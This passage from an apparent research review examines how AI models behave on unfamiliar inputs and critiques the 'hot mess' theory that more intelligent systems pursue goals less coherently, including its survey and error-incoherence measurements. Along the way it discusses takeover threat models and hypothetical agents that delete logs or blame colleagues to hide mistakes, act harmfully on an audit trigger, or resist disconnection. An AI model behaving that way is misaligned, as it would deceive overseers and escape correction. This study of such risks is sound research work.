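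Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a correct answer scored +2 and both a wrong answer and abstaining scored −3, a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75, which is better than −3, and the model guessed. It abstained when abstaining carried no penalty.

These defaults are distributions over answers, which complicates the dispute about erratic behavior. A model that has reverted perfectly to an even spread may answer A today and C tomorrow, so its individual answers are unpredictable even though their probabilities are predictable. The experiments also used only models fine-tuned for a single narrow task, and they don't show what happens when a question is only partly familiar, as most real questions are.

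Ordinary training seems to favor guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, where "I don't know" scores no better than a mistake. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the open model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. The researchers then retrained it, rewarding honest admissions of uncertainty as much as correct answers. On one trivia test, the retrained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though its total number of correct answers fell modestly.

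A model may guess even when it has some internal sign that it shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. The difference distinguished the two kinds of question fairly well, but it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers traced this to a small share of each model's components, where those that favor answering act early and those that favor abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

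More capable models may also have default responses that are harder to notice. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 manga by an artist who did not exist. In one family of models, the smaller ones tended to repeat themselves, while the larger ones made up more titles and other facts. Invented answers rose from about 15% of the output in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. These were mostly base models from 2023 or earlier, and no model in that family abstained. Llama 3 70B, a stronger model with instruction training, more often stopped early or changed the subject.

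### Corrupted and missing input

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and found that models sometimes still answered correctly because their internal processing had partly repaired the damage. Even small networks trained only on clean text did this.

The older picture is more accurate when the text is closer to nonsense. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built prompts by picking random points in a space that represents fragments of text and taking the fragment nearest to each point. They then searched for the prompts that produced the most extreme results. They got all ten open models they tested to produce extremely long or repetitive output, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce extremely long output. The researchers warn that their probabilities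 don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The result shows that such failures exist in every model they tried, but it doesn't show that nonsense usually causes them.

An absent input can be worse than a garbled one because nothing in the reply looks wrong. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without attaching any. The models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. It often answered "normal", but in total it named diseases more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive a baseless cancer diagnosis.

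*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that the model answers as if it had filled in a missing image from the question because training never includes missing images. This is similar to the explanation for constant answers. Training the model to decline eliminated the problem for blank images. The model still made some errors when given a real image of the right type from another case, and it began declining some questions about suitable images.

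### From single predictions to agents

Robots provide the clearest examples of defaults in systems that act. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, then showed it pictures of a cat and a dog. The arm almost exactly replayed a movement from its training, though the researchers point out that one would expect erratic movements. Across various strange images, it kept returning to the same one or two movements.

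In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in robot models that take written instructions. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". Models that succeeded in over 90% of the standard tests fell to 0% under some changes, such as moving the object far enough.

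This behavior is highly predictable, but that doesn't mean the robot has the goal of getting the salad dressing. A system with that goal would look for the bottle, or at least stop when its gripper closed on nothing. The robot is better described as a device, in the terms of Orseau and colleagues' test.

Other robot models depend more on their instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success of all four models tested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two recent models hardly reacted when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but reacted strongly when the instruction was empty or its direction was changed. So how far a robot falls back on a fixed routine depends on the model and on how the instruction is changed.

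Results on single predictions only partly apply to agents. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested one-step decisions and left longer tasks to future work. In a longer task, a default action may return the agent to a familiar situation, leave it repeating itself or lead it into an even less familiar one. Feedback can help. In robotics, He and colleagues suggest that replaying memorized movements works well in ordinary use partly because the robot keeps taking new images and choosing again. A language-model agent can also read an error message and try something else, but it may lose track of its goal over a long run.

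A harmless default is also harder to find when an AI has to take a series of actions. Declining a job at the start usually does little harm, but if the office agent stops halfway through moving the firm's records to a new system, neither copy may be complete.

There is another reason not to expect a capable agent to become inert in a new situation. Reversion happens when an input activates few of the features a network has learned. The contractor's notice in the office agent's inbox combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, so it is probably more like the speckled faces than the blurred ones. The agent's behavior will then depend on which learned responses the notice triggers, and these may include the habits of a character the model learned from text.

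## The claim that more intelligent systems behave less coherently

An unfamiliar situation may trigger several of a capable system's learned responses at once. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein doubts that these responses would add up to the pursuit of a single goal, and expects this to become even less likely as systems become more intelligent. The essay is a reply to a common account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, in which developers build a system far more intelligent than any person and unintentionally give it a goal slightly different from what people want. Because the system is extremely good at achieving whatever goal it has, the small difference leads to disaster. In the standard illustration, a paperclip company tells an AI to maximize production, and the AI overthrows governments so that it can cover the Earth in factories.

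### The argument

Sohl-Dickstein's first premise is that this scenario requires a system that is both highly intelligent and "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. An AI whose aims kept changing, or whose actions undid one another, would be unlikely to carry out a plan of that size. The second premise is that coherence doesn't come with intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concludes that AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal competently, and that incoherent AI is more likely to cause harms like industrial accidents or misinformation.

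The weak form of the second premise is that intelligence and coherence are unrelated. In that case, a very intelligent system could still be coherent, for instance because its developers trained it to be. The scenario is unlikely only if coherence falls as intelligence rises, which is the strong form of the premise and the claim of the hot mess theory.

Sohl-Dickstein gives several reasons to believe that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change them, and sabotage themselves. In 2023, when people used language models mostly as chatbots, the models almost never did something unexpected because they had a clear goal of their own, and a small change to the prompt or another random draw could produce different behavior. Complex systems are also harder to control than simple ones, and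 requiring everything a system does to serve one goal is very strict.

Another reason to expect incoherence in unfamiliar situations is that training optimizes a well-defined score, but people then use the model where that score no longer applies. Predicting the next word of a web page has little to do with most of what people ask of a language model, so it is unclear whether its behavior there optimizes anything. In reinforcement learning, the target often isn't fixed even during training, because the algorithm learns partly from outdated attempts and from several networks that change together. This is a good reason not to assume that a model pursues its training score in new situations, but it could still have learned some other goal and pursue that.

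### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking acquaintances to rank 60 entities. Four people each listed one kind of entity: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One person both made a list and rated intelligence, so 14 people took part. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, restates this design alongside newer experiments on how consistent models' errors are.

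Raters judging intelligence were instructed to consider capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Raters judging coherence were given one question phrased in three ways: how well they could explain an entity's behavior "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well the behavior fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity avoided being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. They were to judge machine learning models by their behavior in use, not during training.

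Sohl-Dickstein took some precautions against bias. The raters did not know the hypothesis, each saw the entities in a random starting order, and nobody rated both intelligence and coherence. All had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

The average rankings supported the theory. Within each category (living creatures, organizations and machine learning models), the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent. Raters also judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if it helps the animals survive and reproduce.

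The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein is therefore suspicious of what the coherence question measured, and calls the survey a pilot whose results are suggestive at most. The group was small and had similar backgrounds. Comparisons between categories are especially doubtful, because at least one rater placed every organization above every individual human, reasoning that organizations are made of humans. Sohl-Dickstein also considers that people may see behavior as incoherent when they merely fail to understand it. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones but have reasons that are harder to guess.

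Readers pointed out further problems with *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* in its forum discussion. On average, the raters ranked the AI models as less intelligent than everything else on the list, including ants and oak trees, and only two of the five raters put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The essay doesn't graph humans separately, and one reader who looked only at the humans found little support for the theory.

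Another reader pointed out that the choice of organizations could have produced the negative relation by itself. Suppose that half of all organizations are intelligent and half are coherent, that the two qualities are independent, and that an organization with neither never becomes well known. Then every unintelligent organization that is well known is coherent, but only half of the well-known intelligent ones are. Anyone ranking well-known organizations would find that intelligence goes with incoherence, although it doesn't in the whole population. The same reader thought that this problem didn't apply to the plants and animals, and suspected that the problem there was the word "coherence".

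### What the raters may have judged

Readers of the essay noticed that simple things score well on the question about coherence. An oak tree seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. But an oak tree that needed water wouldn't pull a lever to get it, whereas a rat might learn to. The rat's behavior takes longer to describe, even though the rat is better at getting what it needs.

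The same applies to a thermostat, which Sohl-Dickstein's essay places among the unintelligent but supercoherent machines. It keeps a room at a steady temperature only in the conditions it was built for. If someone holds a candle under its sensor, it will switch off the heating and let the house freeze. A reader made this point about all systems that respond to a stimulus in a fixed way, which seem to pursue a goal only in a narrow set of contexts. This seriously limits the survey's use for predicting what AI will do in unfamiliar situations, because the raters presumably thought of each entity in its usual surroundings, where a thermostat works well.

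Intelligent agents also have more ways to look inconsistent. If a thermostat runs the heater while a window is open, people conclude that it can't do anything about windows. If a person does the same, they seem inconsistent, because they could have closed the window. One reader suggested that as an agent becomes more intelligent, its best possible performance grows faster than its typical performance, so its errors increasingly look like failures to use abilities it has. Another thought that intelligent things seem less coherent because they live in more varied environments. The writer Gwern disputed this, noting that amoebas live everywhere humans do and that thermostats work in space probes and in the deep sea. Gwern instead attributed the difference to humans' more varied behavior, which they can sustain because it gives them power over their surroundings.

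The three phrasings may refer to different things. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post criticizing the newer work, argues that the first two suggest something with a single, well-defined goal. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The third is about parts that work against each other, as when a person repeatedly makes and abandons the same resolution. Someone with many complicated aims could do badly on the first two and well on the third.

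Another commenter there defends the raters, arguing that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable. Similarly, someone who crams a mathematics textbook can solve more problems than before, but the new knowledge is poorly connected to the rest of what they know. The commenter proposes separating "relative coherence", how well an agent organizes its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, from "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together at all. Google may have gained absolute coherence while losing relative coherence. The raters may therefore have noticed a real difference in relative coherence, but absolute coherence probably matters more for carrying out large plans.

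Sohl-Dickstein proposed replacing the raters' impressions with measurements. Researchers could, for example, estimate what share of a company's money or staff time goes to activities unrelated to its mission, or test whether a model performs as well after small changes in how a task is specified. Such measures also involve choices, such as whether to count an animal's play as serving its survival, but other researchers could check them.

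### Whether incoherent agents can be dangerous

Even if coherence does decline with intelligence, it might not decline enough to matter. Gwern attacks the first premise on this ground, reading the essay as assuming that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Gwern retells the essay from the point of view of amoebas, who reassure themselves that humans are too inconsistent to be a threat. Yet humans kill vast numbers of amoebas by cleaning their kitchens, mostly without thinking about amoebas. A person can also break a perfectly coherent thermostat by accident. The US Congress, one of the least coherent entities in the survey, still passes laws that bind both Sohl-Dickstein and Gwern.

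The reconstruction is a stronger claim than Sohl-Dickstein made. Sohl-Dickstein argues that AI systems are unlikely to pursue a wrong goal competently, but still expects incoherent agents to cause accidents. Gwern also considers a weaker premise, that incoherence makes a powerful agent less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much less dangerous. Gwern adds that ordinary estimates of an agent's power may already include the losses from incoherence, in which case subtracting them again would count them twice.

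Sohl-Dickstein's essay raises much the same difficulty and offers a rough formula:

effective capability ≈ total capability × fraction of it that the system applies coherently.

With invented numbers, the formula shows how a system can become less coherent and more effective at the same time.

| System | Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
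| A | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 800 |

System C applies only 20% of its capability coherently, yet it is more than twenty times as effective as System A. When total capability grows tenfold, effective capability falls only if the fraction applied coherently shrinks by more than a factor of ten. System C would be less effective than System B only if it applied less than 5% of its capability coherently.

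The survey can't show which of these cases applies to AI. It collected rankings, which don't measure how fast coherence declines or capability grows. The instructions also told the people ranking intelligence to ignore how well an entity uses it, so they ranked something like total capability. The danger in the paperclip story depends on effective capability, which Sohl-Dickstein recommends measuring in experiments.

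The formula doesn't specify what happens to the remaining effort, which could matter a great deal. If that effort is wasted, the table is right. If it undoes the rest, a system with a coherent fraction of 0.6 makes progress with only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its capability. But it may also go into other projects that the system carries out competently, as with the person who keeps bees and repairs motorbikes. One reader of the essay expects a superintelligent system to have enough spare capacity to run several highly coherent lines of work alongside more aimless ones. If the remaining effort goes into erratic actions, C has far more of it than A, so accidents could become worse even while the system becomes more effective.

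Several readers think that the first premise sets the bar too high. One, who works on the assumption that early advanced AI will be about as incoherent as people, denies that most AI risk research assumes otherwise. Another writes that human levels of coherence would be enough for a more capable species to take control. In comments on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader observes that humans, unlike trees, sabotage themselves, but still decide what happens to the trees. Despite their inconsistency, people also build helicopters and roads, which take long, coordinated work.

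However, seizing control of a society, unlike spilling bleach on amoebas, would take many steps over a long time, probably by many copies of a system, against people trying to stop it. Incoherence would be a real obstacle to that. Sohl-Dickstein has since defended the theory by arguing that if a model's wrong goals differ from copy to copy and from one moment to the next, its bad behavior is less likely to build up into anything large. This seems right. Incoherence makes takeover harder, though nobody has measured by how much, and it does much less to prevent a single disastrous act.

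The essay also argues that incoherence has the advantage of being visible. A coherent system with a wrong goal might cooperate until its goal and human interests conflict, whereas developers would notice an incoherent one at every stage. This visibility helps only if developers can tell incoherent systems from coherent ones, and a coherent system might have reasons to seem harmless or confused.

Finally, the trend might reverse. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that sufficiently intelligent entities may examine their own behavior and make themselves more coherent, and suggests that people do something similar when they found organizations with a mission. He would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together in AI. Developers also have commercial reasons to increase both. One reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that training a system to do useful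 work selects for the product of intelligence and coherence, and that systems unable to stick to a task will lose out in the market.

### Language models as dynamical systems

The survey concerned people's beliefs about intelligence and coherence. Hägele and colleagues later offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence in language models specifically. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines its next one, possibly with some randomness. A language model writing text is one because each new word depends on the words so far and then becomes part of the state. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose changes of state keep reducing a fixed loss, a number that measures the distance from a goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that optimizers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning the chance of picking one at random is zero.

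For example, suppose a point with coordinates x and y moves across a sheet of paper with velocity (ax + by, cx + dy). The point always moves in the direction that reduces some fixed loss fastest only if b = c. If a, b, c and d are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that b equals c is zero. With 10 coordinates, 45 such pairs of numbers have to match, and with 100 coordinates, 4,950 do. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues write that the number of conditions for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. More capable models have more possible states and actions, so they expect the difficulty to grow with capability.

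The result depends on a strict definition of an optimizer. If a = d = −1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, the point spirals into the center of the sheet. Its route is indirect, but it gets steadily closer to the center, and this remains true if all four numbers change slightly. Systems that make steady progress by an indirect route therefore do not have measure zero. But they become rare as the number of dimensions grows, which is enough to support the researchers' broader point that a system is unlikely to be an optimizer by chance.

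Training, however, is a directed search for useful behavior, so the proportion of optimizers among all possible systems doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection by quoting a rebuttal generated with Anthropic's own model Claude Opus 4.5. If optimizers have measure zero among all possible systems, so do systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic, yet language models do both. *Counting arguments and AI* compares training to evolution, which would almost never assemble the light-sensitive protein for green vision from nothing but could easily produce it by modifying the very similar protein for red. Training likewise reaches rare behavior through small changes to a network that already does something useful.

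Sohl-Dickstein accepted the rebuttal's claim and said it was the point of the argument. He argued that nearly every interesting property of a dynamical system is rare, so developers have to work to produce each one, including acting as an optimizer and having the right goal. As models improve, he expects them to get better at doing what developers trained them to do. The dispute is about the failures that remain, and he sees no reason to assume that models become good optimizers before they settle on the right goal.

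Put this way, the argument is sound but much weaker than it first appeared, and it no longer favors incoherence. Systems that optimize the intended goal are a subset of all optimizers, so they are rarer still, and counting possibilities gives no reason to expect a model to get its goal right before it learns to pursue goals well. Which happens first depends on how strongly training pushes toward each. The critical post points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the companies are trying to reduce the total number of errors, not to influence whether the remaining errors are consistent or random.

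He also notes that a model trained until it made no errors would be both a perfect optimizer and perfectly aligned with its training objective. That is true by definition in familiar situations, but it leaves open the main question of how the model would behave in unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent can play CoinRun without error in training whether it has learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

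## Measuring whether model errors are consistent or random

The survey behind the hot mess theory collected people's impressions of coherence, whereas Hägele and colleagues tried to measure it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they gave language models the same tasks many times and calculated how much the models' errors varied between attempts. They reason that a model competently pursuing a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a hot mess should go wrong in different ways. They found that errors vary more when models reason for longer or take more actions. In their blog post about the paper, they suggest that future AI failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents. For example, an AI running a nuclear power plant might cause a meltdown because it got distracted reading French poetry.

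The finding about length is fairly well supported for the models tested. The conclusion about goals is much weaker, mainly because of what counts as random in the score.

### Bias and variance

Suppose someone puts a 50 kg sack on a scale three times and reads 52, 53 and 54 kg. The squared errors are 4, 9 and 16, which average 9.67. On average the scale reads 3 kg too high, and the square of this bias is 9. The readings also scatter around their own average of 53, with an average squared distance of 0.67, which is the variance. The two parts add up to the whole:

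error = bias² + variance.

Researchers in machine learning usually apply this formula to many models that differ in their training data or random starting weights. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and apply the formula to repeated runs. Their score, error-incoherence, is the variance as a share of the total error, with both added up over all questions i:

error-incoherence = Σ varianceᵢ / Σ errorᵢ.

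The scale scores 0.67/9.67, or 0.07, because nearly all of its error is the same every time. The score measures the share of the error that is random, not its size, so a model can become much more accurate and still become more error-incoherent.

For multiple-choice questions, one version of the calculation uses the Brier score. It represents each answer as a "one-hot" list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measures the squared distance from the correct list. A wrong answer differs from the correct one in two places, so its error is 2. If a model answers a four-option question correctly 70% of the time and chooses each wrong option 10% of the time, its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is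 0.48/0.6 = 0.8.

| Behavior on a four-option question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 70% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Right 99% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.02 | 0.00013 | 0.01987 | 0.993 |
| Right 99% of the time, errors all on one harmful option | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

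The last two rows are almost identical, although the model in the last row does the same harmful thing every time it fails. When all errors fall on one option, the Brier version of the score equals the model's accuracy. A model that is right with probability q has an error of 2(1 − q) and a variance of 2q(1 − q), and dividing the variance by the error leaves q. A high score may therefore just mean that the model is usually right. Finding out whether the errors have a common direction would require looking at the errors alone and checking how often two of them agree. They always agree in the last row, but only a third of the time in the row above it. This check takes many runs, because a model that chooses a harmful option 1% of the time has only about a 4% chance of doing so at least twice in 30 attempts.

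The score also depends on why the model chooses the harmful option. Suppose an office agent does something harmful whenever an email mentions an audit, and one of its 100 emails does. It still fails 1% of the time. But if researchers run each email 30 times, the agent fails in all 30 runs of the audit email and in none of the others. Its behavior on each email doesn't vary between runs, so the error-incoherence is 0 instead of 0.99. If the researchers treat the choice of email as part of the randomness, the score goes back up to 0.99. If none of their emails mentions an audit, they find no errors and the score is undefined.

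Hägele and colleagues treated some differences in input as randomness. For two benchmarks, they put ten sets of sample questions before each real question and ran each combination three times. If one set always led a model to the same wrong answer and the other nine never did, the model would score 0.9 on the Brier version, even though chance played no part.

Their main results for multiple-choice questions use another version of the score, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If a run gives the correct option a probability f(correct), its error is −log f(correct), so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The average answer f̄ is a geometric mean: for each option, one averages the logarithms of its probabilities over all runs, converts back, and rescales so that the options add up to 1. With y as the correct answer,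 the formula becomes

average of −log f(correct) = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f),

where D is the KL divergence, the first term on the right plays the part of bias² and the second is the variance. For example, if a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 90% in one run and 10% in the next, f̄ is 50% for each option. The error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.42. The researchers report that the Brier and KL versions behave similarly in their experiments.

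### Longer reasoning and more actions

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. All of these models reason in writing before they answer. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers ran every question or problem at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, so they could express doubt instead of picking at random.

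When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, error-incoherence rose with length. On the programming problems, it rose with the number of actions. It rose for every model, though at different rates. o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. The evidence from the safety questions is noisier, and the plots of the multiple-choice versions leave out question sets without a noticeable trend. In one example, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and resisting disconnection on almost every run. Safety questions without answer options have no single correct text, so the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only the variance. This variance also mostly rose with reasoning length.

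The programming score is hard to interpret because it can count erratic failures as consistent ones. It is based on unit tests, which are small automatic checks of whether the code works. For a single check that passes in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. A check that fails in all 30 runs therefore counts as pure bias, even if the code broke in 30 unrelated ways.

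Error-incoherence was much higher in runs with more reasoning or more actions, even when the researchers compared runs of the same question or programming problem. They made this comparison because models may reason longer about harder questions, which could explain the main result, and accuracy did fall as reasoning got longer. They split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning, and each programming problem's runs at the median number of actions. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate.

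This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but other explanations unrelated to the model's coherence remain possible. A question might have one answer that a short argument can support and three others that require a long one. Any model's long runs would then end in more varied answers because of the question. The result would still help predict that long runs will disagree, but it wouldn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model incoherent.

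In the one experiment that deliberately made models reason longer, a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs, where the longer runs were more incoherent. Models probably write more and answer less consistently when they are uncertain or stuck, in which case the length doesn't cause the inconsistency.

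Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because models use the extra space to notice and correct mistakes. They tried to confirm this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", but got no clear result. They tested averaging more directly, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. For the model that is right 70% of the time, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging sixteen would cut the error-incoherence to 0.2. Averaging doesn't change the model or make the remaining errors more purposeful. Agents usually can't use this method for their actions, because an action such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

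### Whether larger models are less consistent

Testing the strong form of the hot mess theory requires comparing models of different abilities on the same tasks. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend was noisy. This happened because bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The results on GPQA were similar. Of two other open model families, Gemma 3 showed the same rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

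The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM calls this selective, because coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the comparisons. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of Gemma 3's five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings and results were mixed only for the language models. He takes the results to mean that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

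That conclusion is modest and fits the data. But the two settings with a robust rise are the 2023 survey, which recorded opinions, and a toy experiment with very small networks. The setting with mixed results should count most, because it is the only one of the three that measures actual language models of different sizes.

Even the rise on the hardest questions may be a product of the score. An appendix to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) examines how the KL version treats the open models' answers, which were single letters rather than probabilities. Each option the model didn't choose therefore has a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny number. As a result, the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias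 disappears and the error-incoherence is about 1, however rarely the model errs. In a made-up case with three options, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

Over a whole set of questions, the score is roughly

(answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (answers that are wrong).

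Suppose a small and a large model each answer ten hard questions ten times. The small model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and is right six times out of ten on each of the others. It departs from its usual answer 20 times and is wrong 70 times, so its error-incoherence is 20/70, or 0.29. The large model gives the same wrong answer every time on only one question and is right nine times out of ten on each of the rest. It departs from its usual answer 9 times and is wrong 19 times, so its error-incoherence is 9/19, or 0.47. The large model has the higher error-incoherence even though it departs from its usual answer less than half as often.

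Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On both GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three open families.

These measures track how often a model is inconsistent, whereas Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence score tracks how inconsistent its errors are. In the example, lapses make up a larger share of the large model's errors because it has overcome most of its consistent mistakes, and few people would call that becoming more of a hot mess. The rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning is harder to explain this way, because accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, and lower accuracy alone would tend to lower the score.

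### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The toy experiment tests whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue a goal reliably. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that moves a point in four dimensions step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The bowl was far steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the descent harder. They recorded 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each, then trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict every step, digit by digit. They then had each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and compared its final positions with the true minimum.

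Bias and variance both fell as networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Smaller networks followed the correct path for a while and then got stuck. The researchers conclude that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions.

RobertM objects that a small network gets stuck because it lacks ability, not because it is inclined toward some other destination, so its bias is nothing like the wrong goal that people fear in a superintelligent system. Sohl-Dickstein finds the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a consistent tendency, and wonders whether the objection is really about intention. He also defends extrapolating from small systems, because much of the recent progress in AI came from noticing that error trends in small networks continue in very large ones. He trusts such trends more than thought experiments.

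The trends may well continue, but RobertM's distinction still matters, because better skills let a stuck network make progress but help a network with a wrong goal pursue it more effectively. The experiment has only one objective, and every training example points toward it, so there was no second goal for a network to learn by mistake.

The variance in this experiment also comes from a different source, the starting point. At each step, the network always chose its most likely prediction, so it would take the same path every time from a given starting point. The networks responded to their inputs in a fixed way, like the office agent that misbehaves when an email mentions an audit. The experiment shows that larger networks still end up in different places depending on where they start, but it doesn't show that they act at random.

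### From scattered errors to goals

Scattered errors are arguably evidence against a wrong goal. A capable system that pursues a goal can usually identify the action that serves it best, and choosing at random helps only in special cases such as bluffing. For example, a CoinRun agent that has learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin will repeatedly run past the coin. If a model's failures have nothing in common, competent pursuit of a single wrong goal is a poor explanation for most of them.

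The argument doesn't work in reverse, because an error can be constant without serving a goal, as with the program that always prints 54. RobertM makes this point about a broken model and a rock. Sohl-Dickstein agrees about the broken model but says the rock has no defined score until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare the rock's results with the ideal ones.

RobertM also accuses the paper of relying on both the technical and the everyday meaning of "incoherence". One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the word had caused confusion, and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run fit together. The second is closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal. For example, an agent might try to hide a mistake by deleting a log in one run and by blaming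 a colleague in another. Its behavior is inconsistent between runs, but each run makes sense as an attempt to avoid blame.

The revised paper calls the score "error-incoherence", though the abstract of the version that Hägele and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 still calls it "incoherence". They also rewrote the blog post, which Sohl-Dickstein admitted had been hasty and in parts sloppy. The post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where it previously called them evidence. It also describes the link with longer tasks as the most robust finding, and notes that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The revised paper's abstract still includes the prediction that future AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

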